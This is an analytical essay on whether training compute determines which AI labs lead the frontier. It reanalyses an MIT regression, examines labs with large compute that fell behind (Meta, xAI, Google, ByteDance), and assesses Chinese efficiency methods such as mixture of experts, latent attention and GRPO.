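Epoch AI has two lower estimates, which are inconsistent. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical speed, they did between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ operations.

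The choice matters for the main result. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. With the study's slope of 0.79, compute explains the following part of that rise:

| Source of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Operations | Rise explained by compute (of 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson, used in the MIT study | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI, largest cluster and longest run | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, smallest cluster and shortest run | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
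| Epoch AI, list of large models | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

Compute is the largest single factor in every row, but it accounts for the whole rise only in the top row. The study's finding that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards also depends on that row.

Thompson infers model sizes partly from jumps in scores on benchmarks including MMLU-Pro, so using such estimates to test whether compute predicts MMLU-Pro scores is partly circular. When Epoch AI inferred compute from scores for models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, a large error for estimating a tenfold gap.

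Mertens and colleagues reran their analysis without the 16 closed models for which they had used these estimates, and they still found that compute was the main driver at the frontier. The top remaining model was DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2%, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2. They attribute 1.5 of this 1.8 rise in log-odds to compute.

The study's compute figure for DeepSeek's V3 is 10²⁵·⁸ operations, about 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The study probably counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, since its figure matches a calculation that does so. But V3 is a mixture of experts, and only 37 billion parameters are active for each token. With Epoch AI's estimate, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8 rise among open models, so better methods and data probably contributed more than compute did. The same correction would also raise DeepSeek's place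 in the table of developers, perhaps by a lot.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not cover the compute these models use while answering. They report that frontier progress depends less on scale when they include these models, though compute is still the largest factor.

GPT-4.5 ranks first because of this exclusion. On the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the forerunner of the ECI, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from five months earlier, scores 2.16 at its high setting, and o1 scores 2.28.

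The scale also allows a better comparison than the one with Llama 2, between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4 scores 1.60, and GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 higher. By Epoch AI's cluster estimates, OpenAI used between 4 and 20 times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. At the rate Meta's Llama models improve with size, the extra compute should add between 0.25 and 0.50, so compute explains between half and all of the gain.

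GPT-5 then gained another 0.56 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Reasoning methods had let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because applying them at GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time and too many experiments. GPT-5 also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, while using about a fifth as much compute.

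In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year.

Compute used in the final training run may be the wrong measure, because it leaves out experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted. A regression on final-run compute therefore cannot establish how much access to compute matters. Testing that would require each lab's total compute by year, and almost no such figures exist for Chinese labs.

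The relationship between compute and performance may also have changed with reasoning models, which sped up progress on three of the four measures Epoch AI checked. A slope fitted to older models may not hold for models that gained much of their ability through reinforcement learning.

### A ceiling that compute sets

In a later study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined the best performance that developers achieve with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. They used thousands of open models and six benchmarks, with data up to March 2026. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed. They fitted this ceiling to models from one period and then checked whether models from the next period stayed under it.

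On MMLU-Pro and three other tests, the share of newer models under the old ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Among 2,400 further open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, few scored above it either. On these tests, neither Chinese nor Western developers of open models had found a way to get much more from the same pretraining compute. But this check is fairly easy to pass. Across all six tests, a flat ceiling that ignored compute missed the 98% target by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the ceiling based on compute.

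Mathematics was the main exception because its ceiling kept rising. By the end of the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94% on a set of hard competition problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can learn to reason through a problem but seem to store fewer facts.

MMLU-Pro is therefore one of the tests on which scale matters most, and the MIT study relies on it. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with the mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three quarters of the top model's score. But shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 11, rather than 7.5, and the spread in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

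Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model trained with more compute often scores below one trained with less, but the highest score achievable after post-training rises steadily with compute. Compute therefore predicts a model's achievable performance better than its actual performance.

### What ten times the compute is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* regresses its capability scores on training compute, which gives a more direct estimate of how a tenfold compute gap affects capability. Frontier scores rose by 0.55 units a year, so a gain from extra compute can be converted into months of progress.

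| Models compared | Gain from ten times the compute | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Different sizes within each Llama generation | 0.39 | 8 |
| All models with known compute | 0.51 | 11 |
| All models, allowing for release date | 0.28 | 6 |

The comparison within Llama generations is the least confounded, because Meta used one recipe for each generation. But it rests on three generations of four models, and the newest generation implies only six months. The figure for all models is probably too high, because later models had both more compute and better methods. Controlling for release date should correct this, but compute and date rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. Progress also sped up after spring 2024, to about 0.69 units a year, and at that pace the three results shrink to about seven, nine and five months.

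These figures overlap with the measured lag of four to seven months. If Chinese flagships use a tenth of the compute, the lag is about as long as expected, or slightly shorter.

The MIT data can also be used to estimate how often the lab with less compute should win. If two labs are equally skilled, and efficiency is normally distributed across models with the spread that Mertens and colleagues found, a model with ten times its rival's compute outscores it about 87% of the time. With the shallower slope for large models and the same spread in scores, that falls to about 75%. At a ratio of 1,000, the model with more compute would almost always win. Compute looks so decisive in the study because the models span an even wider range, with those at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times the compute of those at the 5th.

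The odds are worse for a whole country. If five American and five Chinese labs each release a model, and each American model uses ten times as much compute as each Chinese one, the best of the ten is Chinese only about one time in twenty. So the claim that nobody leads for long without compute fits the data reasonably well, but it implies nothing about how far behind the others will be. Errors in the compute estimates, like the one for DeepSeek V3, make efficiency look more variable than it is, so the true odds for the side with less compute may be even lower.

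## Labs with large compute that did not lead

Based on the MIT data, a model with ten times its rival's compute should still score lower about one time in eight. A few of the labs with the most compute should therefore fall behind labs with less by chance. Meta, xAI and Google have all fallen behind such labs, and in China ByteDance may have. If compute matters as much as its proponents think, these failures should be rare and the labs should usually recover.

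### Meta

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab was using the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about fifty times as many as DeepSeek reportedly has. Meta had fewer when it released Llama 4 that April. But even if its stock tripled during 2025, as the world's did, Meta had about 330,000 at the start of the year, more than sixteen times DeepSeek's reported figure.

Llama 4 still did badly. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two models Meta released, scores 132.7, while DeepSeek's V3 scores 136.5 (a score that also covers an update from March 2025) and R1 scores 139.3. OpenAI had passed Maverick's level with o1-preview in September 2024, so Meta's new flagship was nearly seven months behind the frontier at release, about the average lag of Chinese models. Cloutier and colleagues blame Maverick for ending the momentum that R1 had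 given open models.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took less training compute than DeepSeek-V3, about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations against 3.4 × 10²⁴. It was a decent model for that amount of compute. Google's Gemma 3 27B took about as much, came out a month earlier and scored 130.7. Meta's own Llama 3.1 405B took 17 times as much compute as Maverick and scored only 127.8. It is unclear why Meta, with so many chips, had nothing bigger to release.

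Meta was also training a larger model, Behemoth, the intended Llama 4 flagship. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that Meta made some of the Llama 4 models by "codistillation" with Behemoth, in which a small model learns alongside a much larger one that is itself still learning. Meta never released Behemoth, and Ho cites reports that the company discussed dropping it in favour of a closed model. The compute figure for Maverick leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth, so the failed Llama 4 effort as a whole used much more compute than that figure suggests.

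Meta then rebuilt its AI research as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired heavily. In April 2026 Ho wrote that the results remained to be seen. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), the new lab released four versions of its Muse Spark model in five months, and on 2 September the fourth ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind two Claude models. That version was in limited preview for Meta's partners.

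Meta's high rank did not last. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a harder version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 at its highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). It cost $6.95 per task, more than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57. Muse Wonder's score may understate Meta's best, since another version, Muse Wonder Full, beat every other model on one of the nine tests. Still, a year and a half after Llama 4, Meta's model was again slightly behind the best Chinese model.

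### xAI

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, bet more heavily on scale than any other lab. At the end of 2025 it had the least compute of the five leading American labs, about 615,000 H100 equivalents, but it had put an unusually large amount into individual training runs. The table compares some of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the models' ECI scores.

| Model | Released | Training operations | ECI |
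|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |

Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much compute as R1, came out a month later and scored slightly lower. This comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and the version of Grok 3 in the table apparently did not. V3, which does not reason at length either, is a better match. Grok 3 beat it by about two points with a hundred times the compute. If each tenfold increase in compute brings at least five months of frontier progress, Grok 3 should have beaten V3 by more than ten points.

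xAI's engineers may not be to blame for this. GPT-4.5 came out ten days after Grok 3, and the table's estimate of its compute, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range, is about the same. So is its score. Two labs working separately got almost the same result, which suggests that in early 2025 nobody was getting much on these tests from a very large pretraining run. Meanwhile xAI's smaller Grok 3 mini, which does reason, scored 140.7, two points more than the full-size model.

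Grok 4 had the highest score on the index in July 2025, at 147.4, but that was only 0.7 points above OpenAI's o3, and the margin of error is about two points either way. GPT-5 passed it 29 days later. Alibaba's open Qwen3 model, released the same month as Grok 4, scored only two points lower than Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute.

In the summer of 2026 xAI fell behind the Chinese lab Moonshot and then caught up. Grok 4.5, from early July, scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, below Moonshot's Kimi K3. A month later Grok 4.6 scored 61, just above K3 and two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5, so the headline of Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) was fair. Grok 4.6 also needed about half as many steps as Opus 5 on long office tasks.

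In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 that month (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). But in the new Artificial Analysis index, released five weeks later, no Grok model ranked in the top six overall or first on any test.

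In November Musk reportedly told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI. He also reportedly renamed its AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX now rents data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. In *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Ehsan (2026) argues that this may be sound business because Musk judges success in AI by revenue per chip, but worries that a short exit clause could undo the strategy.

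A lab that rents out its chips to competitors is evidently limited by something other than chips. The rentals also make ownership a poor measure of compute access, since the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX counts towards Anthropic's total even though a rival owns the data center.

### Google

Google was well placed to lead in 2023. It designs its own AI chips, and its researchers invented the Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. By December 2021, its DeepMind lab had trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using about twice as many computing operations as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. OpenAI offered InstructGPT to customers in January 2022, but DeepMind did not release Gopher.

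OpenAI then trained GPT-4 with more than thirty times Gopher's compute. Google responded with Gemini 1.0 Pro in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. It scored 116.6 on the ECI, level with GPT-3.5 Turbo and nine points below GPT-4. Google had also trained a larger version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is missing from Epoch AI's table, so the company was probably less than nine points behind.

Google has not said how much of its compute it was using for language models at the time. It also needed chips for search, YouTube and its cloud customers, and may have put less compute into language models than OpenAI did. People often blame management, because Google had two separate research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and was wary of offering its search users a chatbot that made things up. The decision not to release Gopher fits that explanation. Google merged the two groups in April 2023.

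Google took between one and two years to recover. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, well above GPT-4o, but Epoch AI gives its May and September 2024 versions the same score, so it is hard to say exactly when Google drew ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly took the record in March 2025 with 144.0, and Gemini 3 Pro took it again that November with 154.0.

This is roughly what one would expect if compute decides who leads among labs with good methods. Once Google had caught up on methods, it could use its chips to pass OpenAI. DeepSeek had excellent methods by the end of 2024, which brought it close to the frontier, but it never led. However, two companies are a small sample, and Google also had more researchers and money than DeepSeek.

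### ByteDance

ByteDance probably has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, which would be about 200,000 H100 equivalents. That is plausible for the largest of five Chinese labs that average about 120,000. Yet DeepSeek has had far more influence. After DeepSeek released R1, several Chinese companies copied its policy of publishing weights, and some have adopted its methods.

However, influence is a poor measure of capability, because outsiders can build on DeepSeek's open models but not on ByteDance's closed flagship model. There is little evidence that ByteDance's models are worse than DeepSeek's.

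ByteDance says its models are among the best. It released Seed 2.1, the latest generation of Doubao, on 23 June 2026. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in agents, programming, and handling images and video. ByteDance also claims the top score on GDPval, a test of economically valuable office work, and a place in the leading group on a test too new for developers to have tuned their models for. If true, these claims would put Seed 2.1 well ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. But developers choose which tests they report, and V4 Pro also looked much better on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those the US government chose.

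DoNews' *字节Seed*, a running list of news about ByteDance's research team, includes an August 2026 report from inside the company that founder Zhang Yiming opposes distillation. According to this report, Zhang accepts a short-term disadvantage to build everything in-house, and the policy has left ByteDance's models behind those of its peers. According to the list, more than 70 people also left the team in about a year, 30 of them for Tencent.

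Zhu Wenjia, a post-training lead at ByteDance, defended the patient approach at a scholarship ceremony in early December. Zhu said that general AI was still in its opening stage and that labs that take shortcuts now may struggle to get near the upper limit of intelligence, according to the financial news service 财联社.

钛媒体's *豆包死磕“10万亿”* (2026) reports that ByteDance had planned Doubao 2.2 for August but still had not released it more than three months later. In the meantime, ByteDance had only upgraded the Pro version of 2.1.

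ByteDance also reportedly plans a 5-trillion-parameter model, which would have almost twice as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) describes an August restructuring of the Seed team that created four new units.

Another likely reason for ByteDance's modest results is its success with consumers. Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025. If serving them takes most of ByteDance's compute, its advantage over DeepSeek in research compute is much less than tenfold.

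### Necessary and sufficient compute

People who argue about Llama 4 often confuse the claim that enough compute guarantees a lab the lead with the claim that no lab can lead without it.

These cases rule out the first claim. Meta had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world but released a model that was seven months behind. Among the leading labs, the one with the most compute is not always ahead. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and its Claude Fable 5.2 took the ECI record in November 2026, though Anthropic may have narrowed the compute gap by then.

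None of this affects the second claim. Of the five American labs with the most compute, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have each held the ECI record at some point since 2023, though xAI held it for only a month. Meta has not held it. None of the better-known labs with less compute has held it either, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and the French company Mistral. Comparing four out of five with none out of six gives better evidence than any single failure, because it counts the labs with less compute that fell short as well as those with more.

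The absence of a compute-poor leader does not prove that compute is strictly necessary. Suppose that each time the record changes hands, the labs with a tenth of the compute have a combined 5% chance of taking it, which is about what the MIT data imply for five labs on each side. The record changed hands about a dozen times between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. The chance that none of these labs would take it in twelve tries is 0.95¹², or 54%, so their absence from the lead would be unsurprising even if one of them could lead with some luck.

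Moonshot is the nearest thing to a counterexample. Its Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite of agent tests. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind the leader on the index as a whole. A lab short of compute can evidently rank first on a particular kind of task.

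The second claim also needs a definition of "frontier-scale" that does not depend on who is leading. Otherwise, if a Chinese lab took the record, someone would surely argue that it had more chips than anyone thought. One could set the threshold in advance at a third of the compute held by the lab with the most. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, all five American labs passed that threshold, though xAI only just did, with 35% of OpenAI's compute. The top Chinese labs averaged about 7%.

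Good models may be a cause of a lab's large compute as well as a result of it. Anthropic could afford to increase its spending on compute so fast because its models attracted customers and investors, and it now rents compute from a competitor whose models have attracted fewer. Earlier success can't fully explain the leaders' compute, since OpenAI had to pay for GPT-4's training run before GPT-4 could earn anything. But because some labs got their compute by already having good models, simply counting how many leading labs have large compute overstates how much compute helps a lab lead.

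### Explaining failures after the fact

There is a plausible explanation for each of these failures. The trouble is that labs that succeeded often had the same problems.

Losing researchers does not necessarily stop a lab from leading. Meta lost researchers to Mistral in 2023, and ByteDance has lost dozens, but OpenAI has also lost many, including the founders of Anthropic, and has stayed at or near the front. Ho argues that rich labs probably have the best people because they can pay for them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for the cost of living. If that is right, labs can partly buy talent, as they buy chips. Yet Meta could match any salary in the industry, and Llama 4 still did not lead.

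Another explanation is that companies with enormous consumer businesses, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance, use their chips for products instead of research. But OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025 and still held the ECI record for much of that year. Focusing on one goal may matter more than total compute. Cloutier and colleagues think Anthropic took the lead in agents because it worked single-mindedly on them while OpenAI pursued "side quests like web browsers".

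Management is the vaguest explanation. Google merged its research groups and recovered. Meta reorganised, had a model in third place for a time and then slipped. ByteDance reorganised in August, and its next model is months late. Companies seem to reorganise after disappointing results, whether or not it helps. Bad training data could also have hurt some of these models, but outsiders can hardly check because none of the four companies publishes the training data for its flagship models.

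The best-supported explanation is that these labs were late to reasoning models. Reasoning methods saved a great deal of pretraining, and their start can be dated to the release of o1-preview. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of that announcement. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model within four months, while Maverick still lacked the ability after almost seven. The same delay explains why the full-size Grok 3 scored below Grok 3 mini. It can't explain Google's trouble in 2023, before any lab had a reasoning model, or xAI's in late 2026, by which time every lab had one.

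Some of these failures may reflect ordinary variation among a lab's models. Models from the same developer differ about 41-fold in compute efficiency between the best and worst tenths, so any lab that releases enough models will eventually release a weak one, and people write about it when the lab belongs to a famous company with a huge data centre.

Accounts of xAI show how easily explanations of a lab's performance change with the latest score. In August 2026 the company was back at the frontier, and observers could have credited its Colossus 2 data centre. Three months later its owner was reportedly telling staff that they couldn't compete. The owner and data centre were the same throughout. The main change was that Anthropic and OpenAI had released better models.

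Predictions made in advance would be more convincing, and ByteDance offers a chance to make one. It has more compute than its Chinese rivals and reportedly refuses to train on the outputs of American models. If compute is the main constraint, its next large model should beat the best from Moonshot and DeepSeek. If it does worse, those labs either have much better methods or gain a great deal from distillation.

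## Whether algorithmic efficiency makes up for less compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods for saving compute, so outsiders know more about their methods than about those of any leading American lab. Some of these methods save a lot of compute, but many reduce the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. A method also narrows the gap with richer American labs only if it helps Chinese labs more.

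### The main techniques

Mixture of experts saves the most compute in training. Google researchers developed the design for language models years before DeepSeek existed. In most layers of DeepSeek's V3, a small routing network sends each token to eight of many "expert" networks, and every token also passes through one shared expert. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the training operations per token that a "dense" model of the same size, which uses all its parameters, would need. The dense model would perform better, though, so the real saving is smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, adopts an estimate from earlier research that the design halves the compute needed for a given performance.

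The design works only if tokens spread fairly evenly over the experts, because an expert that gets no tokens wastes the chip it runs on. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's routing score. After every training step, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

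DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory. A model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, so that later tokens can refer back to it. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 has 128 attention heads, and each would normally store a key and a value of 128 numbers, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 needs only 576 because it stores a compressed vector and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. The advantage over American practice is smaller than the gap between these figures, because Meta's Llama 3 already shrank its cache by letting groups of heads share keys and values.

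Latent attention still compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Sparse attention avoids most of these comparisons. A scoring step that takes little compute picks out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model attends only to those. DeepSeek's V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens before selecting among them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. These savings are much smaller for short texts, where attention is a minor part of the work.

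*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines two kinds of attention. Three quarters of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Each of these layers keeps one fixed-size memory that every new token updates, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A fixed-size memory loses detail, so every fourth attention layer uses DeepSeek's latent attention, which can still look up any earlier token. Moonshot had tried the design in a smaller model, Kimi Linear. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster at a million tokens. A 75% cut would be expected if three in four layers no longer need a growing cache.

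Low-precision training makes each operation faster. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. A single very large value makes rounding coarser for every value that shares its scale, so DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of what sixteen-bit training achieved.

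GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning. Training has to know whether an attempt at a problem went better than expected. The usual method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. With GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and their average reward serves as the expectation. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the weight

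Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. GRPO saves the memory and computation that the second network would need, but the model still has to generate all the attempts.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the 5.6 million dollars

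DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 11.5 times as many, but scored almost nine points lower on the ECI.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of active parameters. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, so all 405 billion of its parameters are active, 11 times as many as in V3. Its compute implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, only slightly more than V3's. If mixture of experts only halves the compute needed, better data and other methods must have reduced DeepSeek's compute by at least another factor of five or six. But Llama 3.1 was not efficient even by American standards, since Google's Gemma 3 27B beat it with about a seventeenth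 of its compute.

DeepSeek puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, a little under two months on 2,048 chips.

The training hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. To do 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each chip had to average about 343 trillion operations a second, or 35% of its theoretical speed with sixteen-bit numbers, which is close to the 30% one might assume for a large training run. This also suggests that eight-bit arithmetic made training much less than twice as fast in practice, perhaps because the H800 exchanges data slowly with other chips. At the same speed and price, training Llama 3.1 would have cost about $62 million, which is a fairer comparison for V3's $5.6 million than an American lab's annual budget.

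The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* acknowledges that the figure covers only the official training run, not the earlier research or the experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of the chips, and the training of the DeepSeek R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. Epoch AI found that final training runs take up less than half of research compute at all three companies for which it had figures, including MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same holds for DeepSeek, the research compute behind V3 cost more than $11 million, and possibly several times that.

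In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, claimed that training on the outputs of American models had let DeepSeek understate its costs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The claim is consistent with the chip-hours reported for V3. If DeepSeek did get valuable data from American models, V3 was cheap partly because other companies had paid to develop those models.

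### The gains in the 2026 models

The same calculation works for later Chinese models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

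In DeepSeek's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2 on most benchmarks. V3.2 builds on V3, so its training took at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and V4-Flash took at most three quarters as many. This is a rather small reduction in training compute for 16 months of work. The compute needed to run the model fell more, because V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters. DeepSeek trained a small model on many tokens, which makes training less efficient but lets the model run with less compute.

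DeepSeek continued in this direction in September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating a response. Its layers share parts of the cache, which it stores in four-bit numbers.

Training V4-Pro, DeepSeek's best model, took almost three times as many operations as training V3. DeepSeek still judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

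In its announcement of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI reports more efficient training, with "overall scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times K2's. That is an increase of 150%, not the 250% that Xinhua reported. Moonshot credits new attention layers, a sparser mixture of experts, better training and data recipes, and a way for each layer to draw on the outputs of much earlier layers. It has not said how much each contributed.

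K3 came out a year after Kimi K2, so Moonshot's efficiency grew 2.5-fold in a year. That is no faster than the threefold yearly growth many researchers estimate for the whole field. Epoch AI compared two American models that took about the same training compute, OpenAI's GPT-3 and its small open model gpt-oss-20b, and estimated that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. If American labs improved at a similar rate between the releases of K2 and K3, Moonshot's gain kept it from falling further behind but did not bring it closer.

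K3 also has 3.25 times as many active parameters as K2. Unless Moonshot trained K3 on fewer tokens, its pretraining compute grew by at least the same factor, and extra compute contributed more to K3's progress than better efficiency did.

### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found algorithms that make attention simpler "by an order of magnitude". He thinks they did this because they had less compute, whereas American labs initially put more compute into an inefficient technique. Anson Ho of Epoch AI offers a reason this might be true. When a rich lab's training runs are many times larger than a poorer lab's, a failed run costs it much more, so it may prefer proven recipes to the risky designs a poorer lab would try.

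But outsiders can't see which attention methods OpenAI or Anthropic use, so Burke's contrast is hard to check. The evidence suggests that American labs haven't neglected efficiency. The open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025 were mixtures of experts with most of their parameters stored in four-bit form. Chan, who considers efficiency more central to Chinese research, also describes American labs and chipmakers working together on four-bit formats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* takes V4's new attention design as a sign that Chinese labs are "largely keeping pace" with advances that closed American labs are also making.

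Scarce compute seems to influence which problems Chinese labs work on. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3 came out. It makes sense for such companies to work on smaller caches and attention that needs less compute. This frees compute for research, but the gain is limited by the share a lab spends on serving customers. If a lab spends a fifth of its compute this way, cutting that to zero would increase what is left for research and training by only a quarter. The same cut would double it for a company that spends half its compute on customers, as ByteDance may.

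Generating text with less compute also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a huge number of attempts. A lab that needs a quarter of the compute per attempt can generate four times as many with the same total compute. This may be the most important way long-context methods save training compute, but none of the Chinese reports includes a figure for it.

### Imitation

The usual example of imitation with less compute is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, and it came close to o1 on at least some benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimates imply that o1 took about ten times as much training compute as R1, though the o1 figure is a rough guess. People often conclude that copying reasoning took a tenth of the compute needed to invent it.

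The numbers don't support that conclusion, because they mostly reflect the base models' compute. The guess for o1 is about the same as GPT-4o's compute, and R1's total of 4 × 10²⁴ operations is about 0.6 × 10²⁴ more than Epoch AI's estimate for its base model, V3. So the tenfold difference is mainly between GPT-4o and V3, which came out seven months later. If efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year, seven months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of 1.9 to 3.8. DeepSeek's own advantage would then be a factor of 2.6 to 5.3, and that holds only if the guess about o1 is right.

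The estimates show that DeepSeek needed little extra compute to add reasoning once it had a good base model. It still had to work out how, and OpenAI had published little about its method. Ho thinks a "four minute mile" effect helps in such cases, where other labs put serious effort into something once one lab shows that it is possible.

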